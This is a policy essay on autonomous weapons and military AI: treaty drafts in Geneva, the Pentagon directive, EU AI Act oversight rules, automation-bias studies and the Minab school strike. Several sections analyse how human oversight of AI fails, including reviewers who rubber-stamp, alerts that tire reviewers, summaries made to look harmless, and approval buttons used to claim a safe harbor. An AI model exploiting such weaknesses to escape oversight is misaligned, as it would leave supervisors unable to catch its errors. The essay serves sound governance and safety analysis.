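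People are much harder to identify as lawful targets than trucks are. Fighters may wear no uniform, and a farmer may carry a rifle. The law also protects soldiers who surrender or are too badly wounded to fight, and to recognise them a weapon would have to interpret gestures, injuries and intentions. Doing this reliably in unfamiliar places would require much broader understanding than a tank detector has, so the developer would have to make the weapon more general. That would bring it closer to the combination of properties that Aguirre most wants to restrict. It is difficult to see how a weapon that targets people could become good at the legal judgement its task requires and still stay safely narrow.

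### Speed, defence and escalation

Guns that defend ships against missiles are the best argument for letting weapons choose their own targets. A missile that skims the sea at 300 metres per second and appears over the horizon 27 kilometres away reaches the ship in 90 seconds, and one three times as fast takes 30 seconds. A crew might be able to approve one shot in that time, but probably not a separate shot for each missile in a salvo, so a rule requiring a person to approve each target could get the crew killed.

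Defensive systems still make mistakes. In 2003 an American Patriot missile battery classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile, and its crew fired, killing both airmen. But few civilian aircraft approach warships at the speed of a missile, and crews can restrict the automatic mode to times of real danger.

Speed is more dangerous when a weapon operates near an adversary in peacetime. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe an autonomous border patrol that mistakes warning shots for an attack and returns fire. If the other side's machines respond in the same way, soldiers could be dead on both sides before either government knows what happened. The patrol doesn't need to act so fast, since it can retreat or wait for instructions without losing a ship. Yet its software could be just as fast and narrow as that of a ship's anti-missile gun. A rule that allows self-defence against missiles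 therefore doesn't have to allow automatic fire at a tense border.

Uncertainty about these weapons may be dangerous before anyone uses them. Simmons-Edler and colleagues point out that governments that don't know how well a rival's weapons work may overestimate them and invest heavily in response. They may also want to test their own in real combat.

### Jamming and large numbers

An enemy can make a remotely piloted drone useless by jamming the radio signal that links it to its pilot. Armies have three main ways round this. They can connect the drone to the pilot with a fibre-optic cable, which limits the drone's range. They can use terminal guidance, which lets the drone finish the attack after the signal drops. Or they can let the drone search for targets by itself.

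Jamming is a good reason to let software complete an attack that a person began, but a weaker reason to let it choose the target. The case for letting software search for targets is strongest where the pilot would lose the link before any target came into view, such as deep behind enemy lines.

Autonomous search also removes a limit on the number of attacks. An army striking with a thousand piloted drones at once needs roughly a thousand pilots. If the drones find their own targets, it needs only the money to buy them and a few people to launch them. A militia could then carry out attacks that used to require an army, and a government could attack a population without persuading thousands of soldiers to take part. Narrowness does not prevent this, because a small, specialised model is easy to copy and can run on a cheap processor.

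Large numbers of cheap autonomous weapons can also help the weaker side. A country that an invader outnumbers may want autonomous drones because it is short of soldiers, and cheap interceptors might shoot down the invader's drones. The overall effect is uncertain. The risk to civilians is greatest if the drones can hunt people, so limiting the types of target they may attack would remove much of that risk and still let the country stop tanks.

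### Battlefield evidence

Armies already use weapons with some autonomy in choosing targets, but outsiders know little about how often the software makes the choice. Simmons-Edler and colleagues surveyed public information from 2019 to 2024 and list many AI-enabled systems in service. One is Russia's Lancet, a drone that crashes into its target. Russian forces have used it widely in Ukraine, and the survey says it "reportedly" has autonomous targeting. The survey also describes an Estonian ground robot in Ukraine that navigates by itself and "potentially" targets by itself.

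Two cases from June 2025 show how much autonomy can vary. Ukraine's military intelligence agency described a Russian attack drone, the V2U, as able to search for and select targets on its own using an Nvidia computing module. That would make it a fully autonomous weapon. The same month, Ukraine sent drones against Russian bomber bases. According to the Ukrainian security service, operators controlled the drones, and some that lost their signal continued under AI control along a planned route to aircraft that people had already chosen as targets. In this case, the AI took over flying the drones more than choosing their targets.

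The public record for 2026 consists mostly of general statements. Chronicle.lu's *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026), a Reuters report, mentions growing alarm over lethal autonomous weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. Other press accounts from the year call the weapons in these wars AI-assisted and semi-autonomous, which may mean that a person still approves each attack. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots uses the phrase "AI in the targeting cycle", which also covers software that recommends targets to an officer. None of these accounts identifies a strike in which software chose the victims without human approval.

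Such strikes may be rare, or armies may not disclose them. Video of an explosion looks the same whether a person or the weapon chose the target, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that some drones can switch between human approval and AI control during a mission. Captured hardware can show that a drone is able to select targets, but usually not whether it did so in a particular strike. The evidence shows that these weapons exist, but it is too weak to show whether they have killed more or fewer civilians than the weapons they replaced.

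### Responsibility and the decision to kill

Suppose an autonomous drone destroys an ambulance. The commander chose a lawful target profile, the manufacturer's drone passed its tests, and an engineer trained the model years earlier in another country. A prosecutor would struggle to show that any of them meant to attack an ambulance or knew that the drone would. The state that launched the drone would still be responsible under international law, so the accountability gap is mainly in individual criminal liability.

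A defective missile raises a similar difficulty, and nobody concludes that armies must give up missiles. But investigators can usually find the fault in a missile's design, whereas they may not be able to work out why a neural network mistook an ambulance for a troop carrier. Good records would partly solve this by showing what the sensors picked up, what score the software gave and which officer approved the settings. The difficulty is therefore an argument for strict duties on the weapon's makers and users, and for a ban only if nobody can make the records informative enough.

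The moral objection to machines that decide to kill would stand even if a drone made fewer mistakes than a soldier. People who hold it think someone who takes a life should be able to recognise the victim as a person and to hold back, which software cannot meaningfully do.

Defenders of the weapons reply that an artillery crew shelling a map square doesn't consider the individuals there either, and that a bereaved family may care more about how many people died than about who or what aimed. This is a serious reply, especially if autonomous weapons save lives. But the gunners, or their commander, have at least decided that this place deserves an attack at this moment, while someone who launches a drone that searches for targets has left that decision partly open. The objection applies most clearly to weapons whose target profile is a human being and has little to do with guns that shoot at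 missiles, so it supports a ban on only some autonomous weapons.

### Would a ban be verifiable?

Inspectors can count missiles and measure their range, but autonomy is much harder to inspect. A piloted drone and one that chooses its own targets may have the same body, camera and processor, and a software update can turn one into the other. A government could show inspectors a drone that waits for human approval, then remove that step in wartime. Armies that expect to obey a ban therefore worry that their enemies will cheat. Hendrycks and colleagues give a broader version of this argument for doubting that major powers would keep to a voluntary pause in AI development.

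A ban on autonomous weapons would be hard to verify, but governments accept many rules of war that nobody can verify in advance. The treaty under which states are discussing these weapons includes a 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons that has no inspection system. Such a ban can still affect what companies sell, what officers train for and what courts punish. Some rules are also easier to verify than others. Investigators at the site of an attack may be able to tell that a drone was targeting people, even if they can't tell how much control its operator had.

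### Ban some, regulate the rest

Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross, which acts as guardian of the laws of war, has recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It would limit the types of target that other autonomous weapons can strike, how long, how widely and how often they can strike, and the situations in which armies may use them, mainly to keep them away from civilians. A person would have to supervise the weapon and be able to step in or switch it off in time.

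Many governments support some version of a two-part approach. In the United Nations' transcript of the *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Switzerland's delegate describes it as clear prohibitions of certain systems and effective regulation of others. The governments disagree about which systems to prohibit and which to regulate, particularly over weapons that target people.

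The approach handles the earlier cases better than the two-property permission does, and its results in these cases don't depend on how narrow the weapon is. The ship's gun would remain legal with a crew in charge. A drone that looks for radars could operate over open sea for an hour, but not over a city for a week. A drone that hunts people would be illegal, however well it performed in tests.

Russia opposes new prohibitions and restrictions. Its delegate argued in September that existing law fully applies to weapons that use AI, and that each state should decide what forms of human control to use. Russia is right that attacks on civilians are already illegal whatever the weapon. But the general rules don't specify how long a drone may search alone or how much its operator must know, so an army with loose limits can claim to comply just as a strict one can. Austria's delegate warned at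 the same meeting that many different national interpretations could undermine the law.

### The Geneva text

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 member states and restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. From 2024 to 2026, its Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) drafted elements of a possible agreement.

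The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (draft of December 2025) defines an autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". A weapon still meets this definition if a person sets the parameters of the target, or if it only damages objects. The draft would prohibit the use of any such weapon that cannot comply with international humanitarian law, or whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. Much of this restates existing law. Unlike the Red Cross's proposal, the draft does not include an outright ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

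The draft also describes "context-appropriate human judgement and control" as necessary, and it advises states to ensure this through several measures:

- a responsible chain of command, with a person assessing the legal obligations;
- limits on target types, duration, area and the number of attacks;
- a bar on the weapon significantly changing its own mission without human intervention;
- a way to deactivate the weapon in time, or a mechanism that makes it destroy or disable itself; and
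- a defined perimeter, with attacks only on military objects.

The last measure would rule out most weapons that seek out and attack people if states followed it. But the draft introduces the whole list with "should", so states could ignore it.

The group adopted its final report by consensus in the early hours of 5 September 2026, officially still the 4th because the chair had asked to stop the clock. Shortly before, according to the UN transcript, he explained that the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. A weapon meets the definition if it picks objects from a category, such as all tanks in an area. But the chair treated a particular formation as a specific group of targets if the attackers had identified it themselves, which suggests that a drone sent only against that formation could fall outside the definition.

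Simmons-Edler and colleagues want extra oversight wherever modern AI is essential to a weapon system and contributes to decisions on lethal force, even if it only advises a person. This would cover software that recommends targets to officers, which the Geneva definition leaves out. Their test would not cover Israel's Harpy, a radar-seeking drone from the 1980s that finds its own targets by simple and fairly predictable rules. Both tests cover a modern drone that searches for people, and neither would exempt it for being narrow.

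The final report kept the definition and the principle of human control but lost much of the detail. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) lists the cuts, which states including Russia and the United States had demanded. The report no longer mentions design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. Explainability and traceability would have helped investigators find out why a weapon struck an ambulance, for example.

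A requirement for people to review military targets identified by AI before a strike was also removed, according to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan, 2026), a summary by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua of a Washington Post investigation. The United States and Russia each brought about ten lawyers to a closed session on the last day, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the edits. The US Defense Department's own 2023 directive contained provisions similar to several of those removed.

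The remaining wording is open to interpretation. Four days before the vote, a statement in Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) urged states to put "human" before both "judgement" and "control". By the last evening, Türkiye's delegate was speaking of "control and human judgement", which makes it less clear that the control must be human. Türkiye added that it did not read the phrase as a new legal standard or as requiring constant, direct human control.

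### The November 2026 review conference

The CCW's members met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the experts' text. Most wanted a treaty, and halfway through the week Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The main proposal was to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states were willing to finish in one year. The United States, Russia and Israel, all large arms producers, opposed binding rules. China had been less definite in September, when its delegate supported further development of rules and asked for a mandate acceptable to everyone.

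CCW decisions require consensus, so any member can block them. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026), who favours a treaty and openly criticises both countries, describes how the wording changed over the final night. The planned protocol became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements, and then just an "instrument". Russia reportedly still objected to the word "negotiate" and to any mention of prohibitions and restrictions. By 3:30 a.m., "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

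The members agreed to draw up an instrument by consensus over the next two years, but left open whether it will be legally binding. The conference's president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thoeni, expects the work to follow two tiers. He says in *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), an AFP report in The New Indian Express, that the work should establish which weapons international humanitarian law forbids and which ones states can regulate, though the mandate doesn't commit the members to that outcome.

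Supporters of a ban could negotiate a treaty in another forum, as governments did for landmines and cluster munitions. Some observers and former military officials quoted by Reuters think they should prepare to do this, while Russia calls other forums counterproductive. Such a treaty would not bind arms producers that stayed out, but it could make their weapons harder to sell and to defend in public. A legislator who adopts the two-property permission before 2028 therefore can't assume that a treaty will restrict weapons that choose their own targets. Unless the legislator adds an exception for these weapons, the main restraints on a drone that chooses and attacks human targets will be the general laws of war and any policy its own army has adopted.

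## Does requiring human judgement make narrow autonomy acceptable?

Requiring human judgement makes a narrow autonomous system safer if the person has enough time, information that the system lacks, and the power to refuse. Many requirements for human judgement guarantee none of these. A commander who sets a drone's search area and an officer who studies each target before a strike both exercise judgement, but only the officer is likely to notice that a target is a school.

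Governments can support the principle of human control without agreeing on what the person has to do. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (*We need to draw a line in the sand*, Prime Minister's Office). He wants to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight. His call, like the Geneva text's wording on human control, could describe several very different arrangements.

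### Four arrangements

| What the person does | Time needed | Information needed | Authority needed | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decides, with software only supplying facts | Enough to reach a conclusion from the evidence | The evidence itself | To choose the action | Nothing happens |
| Approves each action that the system proposes | Enough to check each proposal | Evidence for and against it, ideally from a source the system didn't use | To refuse, even if this slows the work | Nothing happens |
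| Watches and can veto | Enough to notice an error, understand it and stop it | A live view of what the system is about to do | To stop it without asking a superior | The action goes ahead |
| Sets limits beforehand | None during the operation, but plenty before it | How the system performs in that place, and who else is there | To set the area, duration and targets | Every action within the limits goes ahead |

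Approval and veto can look alike on a screen, but they have opposite results when no response arrives from the operator. If an enemy jams the radio link, or the operator is busy or asleep, a drone that needs approval holds its fire, while one that only allows a veto attacks.

A veto also works only if stopping is safe. Stopping is usually safe for a drone that hasn't fired yet. A grid controller that halts during an emergency may cause the blackout it was meant to prevent, so its designers also need to give it a safe state to stop in.

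Narrowness helps most when people set the system's limits beforehand, as with a ship's anti-missile gun, because engineers can then test it against most of what it is likely to encounter. The limits are much less useful if civilians can enter the area after launch.

### What the Pentagon's directive requires

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but doesn't define "appropriate". According to Just Security's analysis *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (July 2026), the American mission to the United Nations explained in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on where a weapon operates.

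The standard does not require anyone to approve each shot, and the phrase "human in the loop" doesn't appear in the directive. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the think tank CSIS, had already made this point about the previous version. The directive sets out how a weapon that selects its own targets can be approved. The legal publication Lawfare describes a common misperception, even inside the department, that it bans certain weapons.

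Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before troops receive it, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the research official, and the three must approve it again. Among other things, the officials check that

- the weapon completes its attacks within the time and area that commanders intend, or else stops or asks for further input;
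- its design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets;
- testers have tried it in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who interferes with it; and
- engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour.

Much of the required judgement therefore happens in offices, long before launch. It can still be valuable, because an approval covers particular algorithms, missions, surroundings and targets, and a substantial change in any of them requires a new review. An army that wanted to use a drone trained in forests in the desert would probably need another review, which is sensible because targeting models can fail in unfamiliar places.

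Several kinds of weapon do not need the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected;
- weapons that defend bases and crewed vehicles or ships against sudden or massed attacks, or that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles, provided an operator supervises them and they shoot at objects, not people; and
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects.

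The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review when the military need is urgent. The directive doesn't cover cyber capabilities, so a program that breaks into networks on its own doesn't have to meet even the vague standard. Human Rights Watch (2023) points out that the directive doesn't apply to the CIA either, and wants transparent reviews and fewer waivers.

The limits of the first exception are unclear. Just Security's analysis describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a drone swarm against a particular tank formation that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered, and the drones search the area for them one by one. The commander chose the formation, but nobody has judged whether each tank the drones now find belonged to it. The directive doesn't make clear whether this is still a semi-autonomous attack.

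Some weapons are semi-autonomous only because their users run them that way. Just Security cites the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that can carry out a whole mission by itself. An operator still decides whether it attacks, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive. The directive forbids a commander to remove that step without specific approval, but outsiders would have trouble finding out if one did so. In 2019 the Congressional Research Service knew of no weapon that had gone through the senior review. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that the Pentagon would not comment on the review of any particular weapon.

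On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews. The deadline was 3 September, but no revised text appears to have become public by early December. The memorandum calls for AI that people can steer and control, but it also tells agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action "as needed", which doesn't clearly require action before harm occurs. In a letter that June, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) questioned whether 90 days allowed enough analysis and asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire, including from mistaken targeting recommendations.

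### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act is more specific about the person in charge. It covers civilian AI in uses that the act classes as high-risk, including safety components of critical infrastructure. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are running. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to

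- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output; and
- stop the system with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

Article 26 adds that the organisation using the system must give this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

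These provisions mostly guarantee that people can veto a system's actions, rather than requiring people to approve each one. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law can relax this requirement for police and border authorities.

Article 14 covers what a supervisor needs during operation better than the directive does, and it explicitly mentions automation bias. But it doesn't set a minimum standard for how well supervisors must catch errors. A provider can supply a clear screen, a warning about automation bias and a stop button without showing that supervisors catch, say, nine errors in ten.

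### Ten officers or thirty seconds

Suppose a targeting system flags 120 possible targets an hour, and an officer needs five minutes to check one properly. Checking them all would take ten officers working without a break. If the army has only one, that officer can spend 30 seconds on each target, check only a tenth of them, or fall behind by 108 targets an hour.

Real review can be nearly that fast. *AI Warfare Is Already Here* (Katrina Manson, Bloomberg Businessweek, 2024) describes an American targeting officer who estimated signing off on up to 80 targets an hour with Maven, the military's AI targeting system, compared with 30 without it. That is 45 seconds per target instead of two minutes, which might be enough time to confirm a tank in an open field, but not to find out who is inside a building.

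The reviewer's accuracy matters as much as the software's. In the earlier example of trucks in a mostly civilian area, about half the vehicles the classifier flagged were civilian. If it flagged 120 vehicles an hour, about 60 would be mistakes. An officer who caught 90 per cent of those mistakes would let six through and one who caught half would let 30 through, but both would satisfy a rule that a person must approve each attack.

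A human veto doesn't avoid the problem, because the supervisor still has to review every action to find the few worth stopping. Where even that review is too slow, as in high-speed trading, firms rely partly on automatic kill switches.

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) draw the same conclusion about AI agents in their companion report to the Singapore Consensus, the research agenda agreed in May. People can't approve every action as agents take on longer and more complex tasks, so the report's principle on human oversight reserves human decisions for defined points, depending on how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is. Singapore's guidance for companies lists four triggers for a human decision: high stakes, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits that the user has set.

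Requiring human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions works well for an office assistant that sorts a thousand files and asks before deleting any. It saves little time on a targeting system, because every strike is high-stakes and irreversible, so a person must approve each one. If the law requires that approval to be careful, the number of reviewers limits how fast an army can attack. Armies will resist this limit, since speed is one of their main reasons for buying the software.

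### Do people catch the machine's mistakes?

In 2003, the supervisors of American Patriot missile batteries failed to catch errors. Patriots shot down a British Tornado and, that April, a US Navy Hornet, killing the Hornet's pilot. A Defense Science Board task force found in 2005 that the Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre describes how the crew in the Hornet case made its launchers ready while the battery was in automatic mode, and the missiles launched without anyone ordering them to fire. The crew could in principle have vetoed the launch, but they misunderstood what the battery would do.

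Experiments suggest that a little knowledge of AI can lead people to trust it too much. Michael Horowitz, who later oversaw the Pentagon's 2023 revision of the directive, and Lauren Kahn tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). Participants identified aircraft with advice from either a human or an AI system. Those who knew least about AI were slightly reluctant to trust it. Those who knew a little more tended to trust it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The participants were members of the public and nobody's life depended on their answers, so the effect may be larger or smaller among soldiers. Still, the pattern is a reason not to assume that a short course will stop supervisors from trusting AI too much.

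Experts with more training are also vulnerable. In a 2025 trial of automation bias, Qazi, Ali and colleagues asked 44 doctors in Pakistan, who had each had 20 hours of AI training, to diagnose six written cases. Half received correct advice from a language model, and the rest received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. Average scores were 85 per cent with correct advice and 73 per cent with the flawed advice, and the gap was 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases where both received correct advice, the gap on the other three was about 28 points. The trial had no group working without AI, so some of that gap may reflect the lack of correct advice rather than the influence of the errors.

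Human review can also be less reliable when refusing takes more effort than approving. For *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues had 2,784 participants check an AI system's suggestions in a data-labelling task. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors. When participants had to correct each error they flagged, they accepted more wrong suggestions. A targeting officer who can approve with one click but must write a report to refuse has a similar incentive to approve.

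Bengio and colleagues cite measurements by Anthropic showing that experienced users of its AI agents let more actions through automatically but also interrupt the agents more often. These users seem to stop checking each step and start watching for trouble. This may be a sensible way to supervise software that can undo its work, but an attacker could exploit it. Researchers at Google DeepMind expect attacks designed to tire reviewers out or show them harmless-looking summaries.

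People alone would not necessarily do better. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's computer correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. A fair test of human oversight would compare the person alone, the machine alone, and the two working together.

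Governments rarely require such a test. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies and found that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect. The policies can also make agencies more comfortable using faulty algorithms, because a person appears to be in charge. Green would require an agency to show evidence that its oversight works before it adopts an algorithm. That would be a large improvement on both Article 14 and the directive.

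### The school in Minab

Maven is a harder case than an autonomous drone, because people officially remain in control. Palantir supplies the software, which combines satellite images with other intelligence and helps officers find and choose targets. In the American and Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

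The Pentagon had not released its findings on what went wrong by 26 November. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir denies there is any evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

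A rate of a thousand targets in a day, or one every 86 seconds, doesn't by itself show that review was careless. If each target took half an hour to check, the work would have needed about 21 people at any moment, which the army could easily have supplied. If each took a minute, one person could have checked them all. An investigation would have to establish how long people spent on the school and what they saw.

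If the press reports are right, more time might not have saved the children. An officer could study an old image of a building for an hour and still not learn that it was now a school. The officer would need a recent image or someone who knew the town. If someone did raise a warning, the problem was that nobody with authority acted on it.

The directive's senior review would probably not have applied to Maven. The directive excludes systems that are not weapons, and it treats a weapon that only suggests or ranks targets as semi-autonomous if an operator still selects them. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, published after the June memorandum, argues that the whole chain of software and people that leads to an attack should count as a weapon system. This would be a useful change. Simmons-Edler and colleagues also warn that labels such as "human-in-the-loop" don't describe how military AI behaves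 in practice.

### Earning autonomy in stages

An alternative to requiring human approval permanently is to start with close supervision and relax it as evidence accumulates. Utah began such a pilot on 5 October 2026 with an AI system from the company Nolla Health that prescribes acne treatments. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes three stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. The system can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin.

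If the physician finds no serious errors among the first 100 patients, the true rate of serious errors is probably below about 3 per cent. After 500 patients without one, it is probably below about 0.6 per cent. (With no errors in *n* independent cases, the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence interval is roughly 3/*n*.) These rates are reassuring for acne cream, because most mistakes are mild and a patient can stop using it.

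A weapon or a grid controller would have to meet a very strict limit on serious errors. Showing that fewer than one decision in 10,000 is seriously wrong would take about 30,000 decisions without a serious error, and the result would hold only for similar conditions. Engineers could collect many of these decisions in simulations, or by letting a grid controller make recommendations while human operators run the network. But neither method fully reproduces a storm that nobody has seen before or an enemy trying to deceive the software.

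The calculation also assumes that the physician notices every error. A regulator could check this by planting known errors among the decisions, as airports insert fake images of weapons into X-ray scans to test their screeners. If the physician caught only half the planted errors, the clean record would be much weaker evidence of a low error rate. Planted errors would also give reviewers a reason to stay alert.

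### Safety and blame

In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at a phone. American accident investigators also criticised Uber for its poor safety culture and for failing to guard against the complacency that automation produces. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company, but Vasquez later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls people in this position "moral crumple zones" because they take the blame for systems they barely control.

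Requiring human judgement does little for safety when one supervisor is responsible for more decisions than they can check, sees only what the software shows, or gets into trouble for slowing things down. It can even reduce safety if the developer spends less on testing because it expects the supervisor to catch errors. Part of the remedy is legal, in that an operator's approval shouldn't release the developer, or the commander who chose the pace, from responsibility.

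Requiring human judgement does little to prevent deliberate misuse. A passive virus-design model already satisfies most oversight rules, because it runs only when a person asks and a person decides what to do with the result. But that person may want to start an epidemic, in which case only an independent check on the user or on the order to synthesize the design would help.

Requiring human judgement does most to prevent accidents when decisions are slow and infrequent and the person can get information the machine doesn't have, such as whether a repair crew is working on a power line that a controller wants to switch on. A legislator could treat a system more lightly for having this requirement if the developer shows, by planting errors at the real pace of work, that supervisors catch enough mistakes. Without such a test, a developer could add an approval button to an autonomous system,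 call the system passive and claim Aguirre's safe harbor, even if the operator presses the button every 45 seconds.

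## Should military and national-security AI be exempt from civilian rules?

Armed forces and intelligence agencies have good reasons to want different AI rules from those for a bank or a hospital, but few of those reasons support having no rules. Most AI law exempts them and relies on other law to govern them. A domain carve-out would make the rules for targeting systems stricter than those for other narrow AI, whereas these exemptions make them looser. In the European Union, for example, software that selects people to kill has fewer requirements to meet under AI law than software that sorts job applications.

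### The European exemptions

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act exempts AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. A private contractor working for an intelligence agency gets the same exemption as the agency. The exemption applies even to practices the act bans outright, such as building face-recognition databases by scraping photographs indiscriminately from the internet. An intelligence service that did this for national security would not violate the act, though it might break other laws.

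The exemption depends on what people use a system for, which can change. Recital 24, part of the act's explanatory preamble, covers the main cases:

- If someone puts a military system to civilian, humanitarian or police use, even temporarily, the act applies, and the new user must make the system comply.
- If an army takes over a civilian system, modified or not, the act doesn't apply to the army's use.
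- If a company sells a system for both military and civilian purposes, the company must comply with the act, but the army can still use the system outside it.

Under the act, a police force that borrows a military drone has to show that the drone meets civilian standards. This may be difficult because the manufacturer may have kept the training data and test results secret. The act requires no check when an army adopts a civilian model, so an army can look for soldiers with a model that its developers tested only on cattle.

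The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Article 3 excludes national defence entirely. Governments also don't have to apply the treaty to national security, on the understanding that they still respect international law, including human rights, and their own democratic institutions. This national-security exemption is a little better than the EU's because it states a standard that still applies, but the treaty doesn't require governments to show anyone that they meet it.

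Diplomatic talks have also separated military from civilian AI. Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink (2025), in *Addressing the Risks That Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security*, point out that the talks on the UN's Global Digital Compact largely left out the conversion of civilian AI into weapons, because military uses were beyond their scope. The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons have also paid little attention to such conversion, and have concentrated on AI that armed forces develop.

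### The American framework of 2024

The United States has no general AI statute. The White House budget office sets rules for how federal agencies use AI, but neither its 2024 rules nor the 2025 rules that replaced them cover national security systems. This legal category includes computer systems for intelligence, military command and weapons.

The Biden administration wrote separate rules for these systems in October 2024, in a framework that accompanied a national security memorandum. It prohibited agencies from using AI to do several things, including

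- tracking people solely because they exercise their constitutional rights;
- inferring someone's religion, race or politics from biometric data alone;
- estimating civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff; and
- removing people from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

For other high-impact uses, agencies had to assess risks, test the system and train its operators, though senior officials could waive these requirements.

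The framework is good evidence that a government can write AI rules for its own secret work. Several of its prohibitions were also domain carve-outs. For example, a system that only estimated casualties would have been narrow, but it would still have needed rigorous testing.

However, no statute backed the framework. In January 2025 Donald Trump revoked the executive order that had called for the memorandum, and ordered a review of policies made under that order. NSPM-11, a memorandum the White House issued in June 2026, now sets policy on military and intelligence AI and puts much more weight on rapid deployment. The 2024 prohibitions are therefore not a reliable restraint on agencies today.

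### Which reasons support separate rules?

The EU has a sound legal reason not to regulate military and national-security AI. Its treaties make national security the sole responsibility of each member state. But national parliaments have the power that the EU lacks, so this is a reason for them to write the rules instead. The reason doesn't apply to the US Congress, which already funds and regulates the armed forces.

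Secrecy is a reason to change who checks military AI. An army can't publish the weaknesses of its targeting software, because an enemy would exploit them, but inspectors with security clearances could examine the software in private. The AI Act already has a similar compromise for police and border forces, which register high-risk systems in a non-public section of the EU's database. Without cleared inspectors, military AI may have no outside check at all. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, warn that corporate secrecy protects the developers of military AI while classification hides how armies use it.

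The best reason for separate rules on combat is that the law of war exists to govern it. A civilian product law treats injury to a person as a failure, so it can't sensibly govern a weapon. Most states have joined a protocol to the Geneva Conventions that requires them to review the legality of new weapons, but they carry out these reviews themselves and rarely publish them. The law of war also has little bearing on an intelligence agency that reads the messages of its own country's citizens in peacetime, so it can't justify the whole national-security exemption.

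Military necessity is a reason to approve changes quickly. If an enemy finds a new way to jam drones, engineers may have to change the software overnight, and people could die if they had to wait months for a certificate. A temporary waiver would solve that problem. But necessity is a poor reason to skip testing altogether, because unreliable weapons can also kill friendly forces, as the Patriot batteries did in 2003.

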